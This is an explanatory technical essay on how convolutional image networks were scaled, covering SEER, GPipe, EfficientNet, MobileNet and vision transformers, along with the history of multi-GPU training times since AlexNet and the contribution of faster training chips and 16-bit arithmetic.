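Goyal, Duval and colleagues increased SEER to 10 billion weights in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022). They first trained variants of the 693-million-weight network on 100 million images. Narrower, deeper variants were no more accurate than the original, and larger input images helped only modestly. A variant that was both wider and deeper did better. For the final network, they kept the original 27 blocks and widened the layers, because this made training faster.

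The 10-billion-weight network had a top-1 accuracy of 85.8% on ImageNet, against 84.5% for the version with 693 million weights. That is a small gain for over 14 times the weights, but ImageNet accuracy understates what the extra weights contributed. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because image networks tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.7%.

BiT was more accurate than SEER on ImageNet with less than a tenth of the weights. BiT was pretrained with labels and SEER without them, but the two also differed in design, images and training schedule, so the comparison does not show how much the labels helped.

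### Splitting a network across chips

SEER's 10 billion weights fill 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Training it took another 40 gigabytes for the running totals used to update the weights, and more for the outputs of its layers. Ordinary data parallelism does not solve this memory problem, because every chip must hold a complete copy of the network.

One solution is pipeline parallelism, a kind of model parallelism that gives each chip a consecutive group of layers. AlexNet's designers had instead divided the filters within each layer. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) described a software library that applies pipeline parallelism to any network made up of a sequence of layers.

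Simply splitting a network by layers across several chips leaves most of the chips idle, because each must wait for the previous one to finish. The same happens in reverse during the backward pass. GPipe reduces the waiting by dividing each batch into micro-batches. As soon as a chip finishes one micro-batch, it passes the result on and starts the next, so several chips can work at once. The chips add up the gradients from all the micro-batches and update the weights only at the end of the batch, so each update still uses the full batch.

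With K chips and M micro-batches, if every chip has the same amount of work:

share of time idle = (K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

Four chips each spend 3/4 of the time waiting if the batch is undivided, and 3/19, or 16%, if it is split into 16 micro-batches. Huang and colleagues found the waiting negligible with at least four micro-batches per chip, partly because chips could use the time to redo earlier calculations.

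Those repeated calculations save memory because each chip keeps only the outputs at the boundary of its group of layers during the forward pass, and recomputes the others during the backward pass. On a chip with 8 gigabytes of memory, Huang and colleagues could train an AmoebaNet with at most 82 million weights by ordinary methods. Recomputation and micro-batches raised the limit to 318 million, and spreading the network over eight chips raised it to 1.8 billion. They reported no accuracy for the largest network. The 557-million-weight AmoebaNet-B, which they trained fully, used four groups of layers.

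With 32 micro-batches, AmoebaNet trained only 2.9 times as fast on eight chips as on two, despite the fourfold increase in chips, because some groups of layers required more computation than others. A transformer, whose layers are all alike, trained 3.5 times as fast with the same increase in chips.

SEER's training used a different method, fully sharded data parallelism. Each of the 496 GPUs processed its own images but stored only a slice of every layer. The GPUs exchanged slices to assemble each layer just before using it, then discarded the parts that belonged to other GPUs. This takes more communication than GPipe, which sends only layer outputs between neighbouring chips.

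Some large networks did not need to be split across chips. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained BiT, which has 928 million weights, with eight images per chip, on chips with far more memory than those used for AlexNet. The need to split networks became pressing above a billion weights, or at smaller sizes when the images were large.

### Scaling depth, width and image size together

Designers who want a larger network can add layers, add filters or use larger images. EfficientNet, a family of networks that Google introduced in 2019, increases all three in fixed proportions. *Google is all you need* (2025) describes the rule in terms of three constants, α, β and γ, and one factor, φ, that sets the overall size:

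depth grows by α^φ, width by β^φ and image width by γ^φ

where α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

Width and image size are squared because doubling either one roughly quadruples the multiply-adds, while doubling the depth only doubles them. Raising φ by one therefore roughly doubles the multiply-adds. EfficientNet's designers chose α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, so one step gives:

1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.2 × 1.21 × 1.3225 = 1.92

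The network gets 20% more layers, 10% more filters per layer and images 15% wider. *EfficientNet* (2019) compares this approach with scaling the smallest network, B0, in one dimension only:

| Network | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.4 | 77.3% |
| 4 times the depth | 1.8 | 79.0% |
| 2 times the width | 1.8 | 78.9% |
| 2 times the image width | 1.9 | 79.1% |
| 1.4 times the depth, 1.2 times the width, 1.3 times the image width | 1.8 | 81.1% |

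The last row applies the rule twice, with the multipliers rounded. This should give about 1.5 billion multiply-adds, but the network uses 1.8 billion, probably because layers and filters come in whole numbers and the designers rounded up. The comparison is still fair because all four enlarged networks use nearly the same amount of arithmetic.

EfficientNets take longer to train than you would expect from their number of multiply-adds. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* reports that EfficientNet-B5 takes 41.7 minutes per epoch and ResNet-152 takes 7.7, although EfficientNet-B5 has half as many weights and needs 10% fewer multiply-adds. EfficientNet-B5's layers produce over four times as many outputs per image, which the chip has to store and move, and it has to be trained in smaller batches.

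### Small networks for phones

While some teams built networks with hundreds of millions of weights, others wanted networks that could run on a phone. Howard and colleagues at Google published MobileNet in 2017. It replaces most ordinary convolutional layers with two simpler ones. A depthwise layer applies one 3 by 3 filter to each channel separately, and a layer of 1 by 1 filters then combines the channels. For 256 input channels and 256 filters, the weights are:

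ordinary layer: 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824

depthwise and 1 × 1 layers: (3 × 3 × 256) + (256 × 256) = 2,304 + 65,536 = 67,840

Both versions apply their weights at the same number of positions, so the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic both fall by a factor of 8.7. SqueezeNet had reduced only the number of weights.

| Network | Year | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds (millions) | Top-1 accuracy |
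|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 2016 | 1.2 | 833 | 57.5% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 4.2 | 569 | 70.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 3.4 | 300 | 72.0% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 2019 | 5.4 | 219 | 75.2% |

The range of sizes in use widened at both ends. MobileNetV3-Large does less than a third as much arithmetic as AlexNet and has an eleventh as many weights, yet is far more accurate. The largest SEER has almost 2,000 times as many weights as MobileNetV3-Large and does over 8,000 times as much arithmetic on an image of the same size.

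### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers became serious competitors to convolutional networks in 2020. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses an operation called attention, in which each patch draws information from all the others in proportions that depend on the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports that vision transformers pretrained on JFT-300M needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets.

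The ResNet design was already five years old when vision transformers appeared in 2020. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) argued in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that many studies had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks. Their team at Google DeepMind pretrained NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images. They varied the networks' depth and width and the number of training epochs, and the runs took between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and compared the results with published ones for transformers.

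| Network | Type | Pretraining on TPU-v4 (core-hours) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the fine-tuning method raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. As compute increased, the error on held-out pretraining images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sign of levelling off.

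The result supports rough equality but doesn't show which design is more efficient. The transformers had pretrained on about 3 billion images, not 4 billion, and their TPU-v4 times are estimates, since the original runs used older TPU-v3 chips. The ranking also depends on the chip. Smith and colleagues had optimised their NFNets for TPU-v4. They put the time for F7+ on TPU-v3 at "250" core-hours, which must mean 250,000. On that chip, ViT-g/14 took 210,000 and SoViT-400m/14 took 230,000, so the transformers would need slightly less time.

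Most of the largest image models nevertheless became transformers. Smith and colleagues pointed out that transformers have the practical advantage of letting developers use similar components for images and other kinds of data. The strongest transformers had also been trained with far more compute than any convolutional network. ViT-G/14, for example, used over 500,000 TPU-v3 core-hours.

In *InternImage*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2022) tried to close the gap by borrowing from transformers. An ordinary 3 by 3 filter takes input from nine fixed neighbouring positions. InternImage uses the image to calculate where each filter should take its nine inputs and how much each should count. Wang and colleagues call this a convolutional network, and its learned weights are the same at every position, but it is less purely convolutional than SEER.

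InternImage also uses MobileNet's idea of separating the spatial and channel parts of a layer, which cut the number of weights in its largest original version by 42%. InternImage-H has 1.08 billion weights and an accuracy of 89.6%, about one percentage point below the best transformers. The paper suggests the gap may come from the private datasets used to train those transformers. The project later released larger versions, with up to 3 billion weights according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The project's Hugging Face page lists a top accuracy of 90.1%, using only public data.

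Some of the most accurate networks combine convolution and attention. Google's CoAtNet reached 90.9% accuracy with 2.44 billion weights. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports that a smaller version almost matches NFNet-F4+ with half the weights and half the training time. The evidence on adding convolution to transformers is mixed. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports that hybrids had a slight advantage at small compute budgets, which disappeared in larger models. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, transformers beat convolutional networks only with both large-scale pretraining and a few convolutional layers at the start.

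### Where convolution is still growing

No purely convolutional network since 2022 appears to have exceeded SEER's 10 billion weights. Researchers still use large convolutional networks, but most are much smaller than SEER. ConvNeXt, introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), is a common choice. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), which studies networks as models of the brain's visual system, includes ConvNeXts with up to 846 million weights and training sets of up to 2.2 billion images.

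Large transformers can also be used to train smaller convolutional networks through distillation, in which the small network learns to reproduce the large one's outputs. In 2025, Meta used DINOv3, a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights, to train ConvNeXts with at most 198 million weights.

Hybrid networks that process DNA use convolution at a larger scale. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and processes sequences of up to a million DNA letters. Most of its layers use convolution along the sequence, which takes less computation than attention on sequences this long, but it also has attention layers.

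## Did training time really fall from weeks to hours by 2015?

AlexNet took five to six days to train on two chips in 2012, but under 16 hours on eight in 2014. Published results don't show training times falling to hours for the largest networks of the period, some of which still took two to three weeks in late 2014.

The claim comes from Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of neural networks, who reviewed the field in Nature in May 2015. They wrote that recent convolutional networks had 10 to 20 layers, hundreds of millions of weights and billions of connections. Training such networks could have taken weeks two years earlier, but they said progress in hardware, software and parallel methods had cut this to "a few hours". They did not name a specific network or cite a measurement to support the claim.

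AlexNet is too small to fit that description, with eight layers, 61 million weights and 0.72 billion connections. VGG and Deep Image come closest, with 138 to 213 million weights, but most of the published timings are for AlexNet.

### Training times for AlexNet

Other researchers soon repeated AlexNet's training on newer hardware. *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013) reports 10.5 days for 100 epochs on one Nvidia Titan, equivalent to 226.8 hours for the usual 90 epochs. *GPU Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent to Speed Up Neural Network Training* (Paine, Jin and colleagues, 2013) reports about 10.7 days on one K20X. In April 2014, Krizhevsky reported 98.05 hours on one K20 and 15.68 hours on eight.

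| Run | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AlexNet, 2012 | 2 GTX 580 | about 132 | 264 |
| *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* | 1 Titan | 227 | 227 |
| *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* | 4 GPUs | 104 | 415 |
| Paine and colleagues | 1 K20X | 257 | 257 |
| Krizhevsky | 1 K20 | 98 | 98 |
| Krizhevsky | 8 K20 | 15.7 | 125 |

Training was 8.4 times faster in the last row than in the first, because it used four times as many chips and each chip did about 2.1 times as much useful work per hour. A K20 running alone did 2.7 times as much work per hour as one of the 2012 chips, but eight running together lost 22% of their potential, mostly to communication.

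Better software probably explains much of the gain per chip. The K20X and the K20 are closely related, yet the K20X run took 2.6 times as long. Paine and colleagues built their system on the public code from the original AlexNet project. They do not give the number of epochs in their single-chip run, so the comparison is approximate.

The 2014 network also differs slightly from AlexNet because it drops the split between two chips. Krizhevsky writes that it has 0.2% more parameters and 2.4% fewer connections than AlexNet, but the filter counts printed in the paper (64, 192, 384, 384 and 256) would give 839 million connections, 16% more than AlexNet. With 256 filters in the fourth layer, the network would have 0.2% more weights and 1.4% fewer connections than AlexNet, so the second 384 is probably a misprint. If it is correct, each chip did about 2.4 times as much work per hour as in 2012.

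### How to divide the work among chips

Chips that train one network together have to exchange data, and the amount depends on how they divide the work. Under data parallelism they exchange gradients, and under model parallelism the outputs of units, because a unit on one chip may take input from units on another. AlexNet's layer sizes give these amounts for a batch of 128 images:

| Layers | Gradients, under data parallelism | Unit outputs, under model parallelism |
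|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.3 million | up to 83 million |
| Fully connected | 58.6 million | 2.2 million |

Krizhevsky proposed using data parallelism for the convolutional layers, which have few weights but many units, and model parallelism for the fully connected layers, which have many weights but few units, because each method is more efficient there. Earlier systems had used the same method, or the same mixture, in every layer. On four GPUs, *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* reports training times of 7.2 days with data parallelism alone and 4.8 days with a mixture of the two methods, only 1.5 and 2.2 times as fast as one GPU.

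With eight chips, Krizhevsky's method works as follows:

1. Each chip takes its own batch of 128 images and runs them through its copy of the convolutional layers.
2. The first chip sends the outputs of its last convolutional layer to all the others. Every chip holds an eighth of the units in each fully connected layer and computes those units for the first chip's 128 images.
3. The chips run the backward pass through the fully connected layers and return the resulting gradients to the first chip. Meanwhile, the second chip sends out its own outputs, and so on until all eight have had a turn.
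4. Each chip continues the backward pass through its convolutional layers.
5. To combine the gradients of the convolutional weights, each chip collects one eighth of them from all the others, adds them up and sends the totals back.

Taking turns lets the chips do most of their communication while they compute. Only the first of the eight transfers has no computation to overlap with. The chips could instead gather all 1,024 images before starting on the fully connected layers, but they would have to wait for the whole transfer and need more memory. Or each chip could contribute 16 images to every group of 128. This uses all the chips' outgoing links at once, and Krizhevsky expected it to work better with many chips, but the published times are for the version in which the chips take turns.

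AlexNet's final layer also had to change, because it turns its 1,000 outputs into probabilities that add up to one, which makes each output depend on all the others. Krizhevsky replaced it with 1,000 independent yes-or-no outputs, which worked equally well and let the chips compute each one separately.

### Limits of the eight-chip system

The speedup was nearly proportional to the number of chips up to four, then began to fall below that rate. The table lists batch sizes for the convolutional and fully connected layers, and errors measured on a single central crop of each validation image.

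| Chips | Batch sizes | Top-1 error | Hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 and 128 | 42.33% | 98.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 256 and 256 | 42.63% | 50.24 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 512 and 512 | 42.59% | 26.20 | 3.74 |
| 8 | 1,024 and 1,024 | 43.28% | 15.68 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 1,024 and 128 | 42.86% | 15.91 | 6.16 |

One reason is that the fully connected layers give each chip too little to do. Krizhevsky works through the case of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units. Each of eight chips computes 512 units, so for one image it needs:

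arithmetic: 4,096 × 512 × 2 = 4.2 million FLOP, or 2.09 microseconds at 2 trillion FLOP/s

communication: 4,096 numbers × 4 bytes = 16,384 bytes, or 2.73 microseconds at 6 gigabytes per second

In the fully connected layers, adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does, but each still has to receive all 4,096 inputs. At these speeds, communication takes longer than arithmetic once there are more than six chips. The overall slowdown is limited because these layers account for only about 8% of AlexNet's arithmetic.

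The machine was another limit. Its eight GPUs were in two groups of four. GPUs within a group could communicate at full speed, but traffic between the groups had to pass through the computer's main memory, which halved the speed when all eight communicated at once.

Larger batches also made the network less accurate. Krizhevsky recovered some of the lost accuracy by updating the fully connected weights after each turn, so that those layers still used batches of 128. This added 14 minutes to the eight-chip run and lowered its error by 0.4 percentage points. When he made the batch eight times larger, he also multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by eight. In theory, he should have multiplied it by the square root of eight, and he could not explain why the larger increase worked better.

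The remaining loss of accuracy was about half a percentage point. *FireCaffe* (2015), a paper on training with larger clusters, puts the loss at 1.8 points and calls it hard to explain. That figure seems to be the difference between Krizhevsky's eight-chip accuracy of 57.1% and the 58.9% that *FireCaffe* reports for its own AlexNet, trained for 100 epochs. Krizhevsky's single-chip accuracy was 57.7%, so most of the 1.8-point gap did not come from using several chips.

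### Asynchronous training and larger clusters

In the eight-chip system, all the chips have to finish a batch before any can start the next. Asynchronous training avoids this wait. Each chip trains its own copy of the network, sends its gradients to a central server when it is ready, and collects the latest weights from the server. But some gradients are out of date when they arrive, because other chips have already changed the weights.

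Google's DistBelief system trained this way in 2012 on thousands of processor cores. Many copies of a network shared one set of weights through the server, and each copy could be spread over several machines. Paine and colleagues note that DistBelief produced the best result then available on a benchmark of 14 million images. Microsoft's Project Adam, from 2014, also trained asynchronously on a cluster of ordinary servers.

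Paine and colleagues tried the method with GPUs, training AlexNet on the Blue Waters supercomputer. Copying weights out of a GPU was slow, so each of their eight GPUs exchanged updates only once every 600 batches. After 3.3 days, the network reached its lowest error, about 45%, or 42.2% with predictions averaged over ten crops, and then began to overfit. The team called this a 3.2-fold speedup over their single-GPU run of 10.7 days. Krizhevsky's run on eight GPUs reached a lower single-crop error in less than a quarter of the 3.3 days.

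The eight chips may also have done far more work in total than a single chip would have. Paine and colleagues put the low point at epoch 22. If their single-chip run lasted the usual 90 epochs, one chip could have completed 22 epochs in 2.6 days, less time than the eight chips took. So each chip probably made 22 passes through the data, for a total of 176, about twice the usual number.

Their other experiments help explain the low efficiency. When training started from random weights, adding chips slowed early progress, and runs with 16 or 32 chips were much slower. Paine and colleagues suspected that the chips' early gradients point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, so they trained a network on one chip for 12 hours before adding more. From that starting point, eight chips exchanging updates every 100 batches reached a training error of 58%, compared with 70% for one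 chip. Exchanging updates every 900 batches gave an error about four percentage points higher, even though the chips processed more images in the same time.

In 2013, Adam Coates and colleagues instead built a GPU cluster that used model parallelism. Copying a gigabyte of gradients over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds, while a GPU could compute the gradients for one image in milliseconds. The team used faster links between machines and gave each GPU one region of the image, so the GPUs only had to exchange outputs near the edges of their regions. According to Paine and colleagues, the cluster could train a billion-weight network first built at Google, using far fewer machines than Google had.

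The billion-weight network was not convolutional, because each position in the image had its own weights. Krizhevsky thought the same division could work for convolutional networks, but warned that with eight or more chips, each region would become small and the computation could be inefficient. The network is therefore no evidence that large convolutional networks trained in hours.

### Training times for the largest networks

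VGG is a better test of the 2015 claim. Simonyan and Zisserman trained each version for 74 epochs, which took two to three weeks on four Titan Black GPUs. For the 19-layer version, the compute formula gives:

3 × 2 × 19.6 billion × 1.28 million × 74 = 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 24 times AlexNet's training compute. If that version took the full three weeks, each chip did about 1.5 trillion useful FLOP/s, three times as many as each of AlexNet's chips did in 2012. VGG was trained on twice as many chips as AlexNet, with much faster hardware and software, but it was a much larger network.

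Training VGG was relatively easy to divide among GPUs. Simonyan and Zisserman used data parallelism in every layer, and four GPUs were 3.75 times as fast as one. The same method had made AlexNet's training only 1.5 times as fast. VGG uses each of its weights far more often than AlexNet does, so the GPUs do more computation for each gradient they exchange.

In early 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues trained their large networks with a simpler version of Krizhevsky's multi-GPU method. They used data parallelism for the convolutional layers and ran the fully connected layers on a single GPU, since these took little time. Training was 3.8 times as fast on four GPUs as on one, and 6.0 times as fast on eight.

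Baidu went further with Deep Image. Wu and colleagues reported that a network trained on 32 GPUs reached 80% accuracy on the validation images 24.7 times as fast as on one GPU. At that rate, ten days of training would take just under ten hours. But the test used a network with 11 weight layers, not the 16-layer version with 213 million weights. The measurement also stopped before training was complete. The 80% is probably top-5 accuracy, and the best Deep Image network reached 94.6%.

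Deep Image's accuracy results have a separate problem. ImageNet (2015) told contestants that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit results to the contest's test server at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48. Extra submissions let a team use test scores to pick the best of many similar networks, or choose methods that happen to suit the test images. The organisers said the results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to submit again for 12 months. The team apologised, and Wu and colleagues later withdrew the paper, citing a mistake related to the submissions. This doesn't affect the speedup, which depends on training times and on validation images that teams can score themselves.

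The clearest examples of training in hours are networks with few weights. *FireCaffe*, published six months after the claim in Nature, reports training Network-in-Network, which has an eighth of AlexNet's weights, in 11 hours on 32 GPUs with the same accuracy as on one GPU. Changing the batch size reduced this to 6 hours. The same team trained GoogLeNet, which has 7 million weights, in 10.5 hours on 128 GPUs.

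VGG would probably have taken days even on Baidu's cluster. The four-chip times imply that one Titan Black would have needed 1,260 to 1,890 hours, which a 24.7-fold speedup would cut to between 51 and 77 hours. Finishing in five hours would have taken 250 to 380 chips, even with no time lost to communication, and FireCaffe reported only a 39-fold speedup from 128 chips when training Network-in-Network. LeCun worked at Facebook and Hinton at Google, and either company may have had faster systems it had not described publicly. In the published results, "a few hours" was roughly right for small networks on large clusters, but networks with more than a hundred million weights still took days or weeks.

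## How much did faster chips contribute?

The newest training chip on sale in late 2026, NVIDIA's Rubin, has a peak speed about 2,500 times that of a GTX 580, the type of chip used to train AlexNet. In the 16 years between the two chips, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic became about 80 times faster. The remaining factor of about 30 comes from using numbers with fewer bits and from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

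### Training chips since 2010

The table gives each chip's peak speed in a number format suited to training on that chip. The last three rows are Google's TPUs, which were designed for neural networks rather than graphics.

| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Number format | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.58 | 32-bit | 3 | 192 |
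| K40 | 2013 | 4.29 | 32-bit | 12 | 288 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 16-bit | 16 | 732 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16-bit | 16 or 32 | 900 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 16-bit | 40 or 80 | 1,555 or 2,039 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 16-bit | 80 | 3,350 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 16-bit | 288 | 19,200 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 16-bit | 32 | 900 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 16-bit | 32 | 1,200 |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 12,600 | 4-bit | 216 | 6,528 |

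Datasheets can overstate the speed available for training. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet gives two figures for 16-bit arithmetic, 312 and 624 trillion FLOP/s. The higher one applies only when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern, which they aren't in ordinary training. For the H100, NVIDIA gives only the figure for weights with this pattern, 1,979 trillion. The table instead uses 990 trillion, the figure for ordinary matrices in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

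NVIDIA has also changed its memory bandwidth figure for Rubin, from 22,000 gigabytes per second in a preliminary datasheet from June 2026 to 19,200 on its current product page. The chip is shipping in volume, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) covers the first quarter of sales of the systems built around it.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) introduced Google's latest design in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the 8t is for training and the 8i is for running trained models. The 8t's speed figure is for 4-bit numbers, so the fair comparison is with Rubin's 4-bit training speed of 35,000 trillion FLOP/s rather than its 16-bit speed of 4,000 trillion.

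### Why graphics chips suit convolution

A graphics chip draws a scene by applying the same short calculation to millions of pixels, so it has thousands of small arithmetic units that follow the same instructions on different data. Convolutional layers suit this design because all the outputs in a feature map use the same weights and can be computed independently. For a batch of 128 images, AlexNet's second layer computes 24 million of these outputs, each a sum of 1,200 products.

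Convolution reuses the same data many times. AlexNet's second layer applies each weight at 729 positions in each image, so a chip that has fetched a weight from memory can use it 93,312 times in a batch of 128 images, compared with 128 times in a fully connected layer.

Wu and colleagues gave this high ratio of arithmetic to data as the reason they built Baidu's supercomputer from GPUs.

### Matrix-multiply units

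A computer can compute a convolutional layer by multiplying two matrices. Each row of the first matrix holds the weights of one filter, and each column of the second holds the inputs from one window. Each entry in the product is the output of one filter at one position.

A matrix-multiply unit is a circuit that multiplies two small blocks of such matrices in a single operation. NVIDIA introduced its version, the Tensor Core, with the V100. Each one multiplies two 4 by 4 blocks, which gives 16 results. Each result is the sum of four products, so the unit performs 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle. The V100 has 640 of these units and runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second:

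640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion = 125 trillion FLOP/s

The unit is efficient because it reads 32 numbers to do 64 multiply-adds. Separate multiply-adds would need to read 128 numbers, and would need an instruction for each operation or small group. TPUs use much larger grids, in which multipliers pass numbers directly to their neighbours.

Shorter numbers and matrix units each multiply the A100's peak speed by four. NVIDIA gives that peak as 19.5 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, 78 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers on the matrix units. The combined sixteenfold gain is above the average for the hardware that Epoch AI studied, where 16-bit matrix arithmetic was about eight times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip.

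### How training works with 16-bit numbers

Sixteen-bit numbers take half the memory of 32-bit ones but are less precise and cover a smaller range. Mixed-precision training uses 16-bit numbers for most arithmetic and keeps 32-bit numbers where rounding would do harm. Researchers at Baidu and NVIDIA described the standard method in 2017.

The first problem is that weight updates can be so small that rounding erases them. In the common 16-bit format, FP16, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.50049. If a weight is 0.5 and the update is 0.0001, the sum rounds back to 0.5. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 0.6, but it would stay at 0.5. The solution is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, where the gaps between numbers are about 8,000 times smaller, and apply the updates to that copy. The chip then makes a 16-bit copy for each forward and backward pass.

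The second problem is that gradients can round to zero. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10^-8, and anything below half of that becomes zero. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the loss, the number that measures the network's error, by a constant before the backward pass. Every gradient then grows by the same factor. For a gradient of 2 × 10^-8 and a factor of 1,024:

without scaling: 2 × 10^-8 rounds to 0

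with scaling: 2 × 10^-8 × 1,024 = 2.05 × 10^-5, which FP16 can store

after conversion to 32 bits and division by 1,024: 2.00 × 10^-8

The remaining rounding error is about 0.1%. The scaling factor can't be too large, because the largest number FP16 can represent is 65,504. With a factor of 1,024, any gradient above 64 would overflow. When this happens, training software usually skips the update and lowers the factor.

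The Baidu and NVIDIA team found that AlexNet, ResNet-50 and several other image classifiers were as accurate when trained in mixed precision as in 32-bit precision. The classifiers needed the master copy but not loss scaling, though one object detector failed to train without loss scaling. TPUs use another 16-bit format, bfloat16. It is less precise than FP16 but rarely needs loss scaling, because it has about the same range as 32-bit numbers.

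### Why chips fall short of their peak speed

From the GTX 580 to Rubin, peak arithmetic speed rose 2,500-fold but memory bandwidth only 100-fold. To reach peak speed, a GTX 580 had to perform about 8 operations for every byte it read from or wrote to memory, while Rubin has to perform about 208. Bandwidth has grown more slowly even when the number format is held fixed, with Epoch AI estimating that from 2010 to 2023, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every four.

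Some layers do enough arithmetic per byte to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, and others don't. With 16-bit numbers and a batch of 128, the forward pass through AlexNet's second layer takes about 860 operations per byte, counting its weights, inputs and outputs once each. The first fully connected layer takes about 120. That was more than enough to keep a GTX 580 busy, even with 32-bit numbers, but it would leave Rubin's arithmetic units idle over 40% of the time.

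The simple steps between layers do far less arithmetic per byte of data moved than convolutions do. Replacing negative values with zero, for example, takes one operation for every four bytes moved. ResNet-50 also rescales its signals after every convolution, and NVIDIA's *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks* reports that this rescaling takes up a significant part of the time for each batch.

The A100 ran nine scientific programs 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as the V100, according to 2021 slides from ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory. The A100's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is only 24% faster, but its memory bandwidth is 73% higher, which probably explains much of the gain. Some programs may also have used its new 64-bit matrix units.

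### AlexNet on a current chip

AlexNet's training compute was 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. On one Rubin chip at 30% utilisation, about what its designers achieved in 2012, the time would be:

4.7 × 10^17 / (4 × 10^15 × 0.3) = 392 seconds, or 6.5 minutes

AlexNet's original training run in 2012 took five to six days on two chips. It would probably not reach 30% utilisation on Rubin if it were trained exactly the same way.

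One reason is the supply of images. Training for ninety epochs in 392 seconds requires about 276,000 images per second. AlexNet's designers used an ordinary processor to crop and recolour each batch while the GPUs trained on the previous one, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* calls this "in effect, computationally free". It would not be free at the new speed, at which images stored uncompressed at 256 by 256 pixels would arrive at 54 gigabytes per second. The whole uncompressed training set would take up 252 gigabytes, so it could just fit in Rubin's memory. NVIDIA used this approach in 2021 for a network that outlines objects in three-dimensional images, whose training set is much smaller.

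AlexNet's batches are also too small. Its 840,000 updates would each have to take less than half a millisecond. A CPU usually starts each step of a GPU's work separately, and this takes just as long for a small batch as for a large one. NVIDIA had to change how it loaded images and scheduled work for ResNet-50 when batches took under 20 milliseconds, about 40 times as long as AlexNet's would.

Updating the weights is a negligible part of AlexNet's arithmetic, but the 840,000 updates would take 53 seconds at Rubin's full memory bandwidth, or 14% of the 6.5 minutes. For each weight, the chip has to read and write the master copy and a running total, read the gradient, and write a new 16-bit copy. That moves about 20 bytes per weight, or 1.2 gigabytes per update for all 61 million weights.

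Larger batches would ease the last two problems, though Krizhevsky found in 2014 that they could reduce accuracy somewhat. A network with more arithmetic per weight, such as VGG-19, would suit the chip better. Training VGG-19 took up to three weeks on four chips in 2014. One Rubin at 30% utilisation would do the same 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP in about two and a half hours.

### Measured times for ResNet-50

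MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by an industry consortium, measures how long a system takes to train a network to a set accuracy, which for ResNet-50 is 75.9% top-1. In the 2021 round, NVIDIA reported 219 A100-minutes. This is eight times the roughly 27 minutes that a server with eight A100s took, so it includes the time the chips spent communicating.

That comes to 3.65 chip-hours. Training AlexNet took 264 chip-hours, 72 times as many, although it required less than half the arithmetic and produced a much less accurate network.

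The result also gives a rough measure of utilisation. This version of ResNet-50 takes about 4.1 billion multiply-adds per image, and well-tuned training reaches the target in roughly 35 to 45 epochs. Each A100 therefore did 84 to 108 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 27% to 35% of its peak. AlexNet's chips ran at 31% of theirs. Useful speed per chip rose about 200-fold between the two runs, in line with peak speed. This gain also depended on software, which engineers had to keep improving to maintain the same utilisation on chips that were harder to keep busy.

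### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Speed grew at almost the same rate from the GTX 580 to Rubin.

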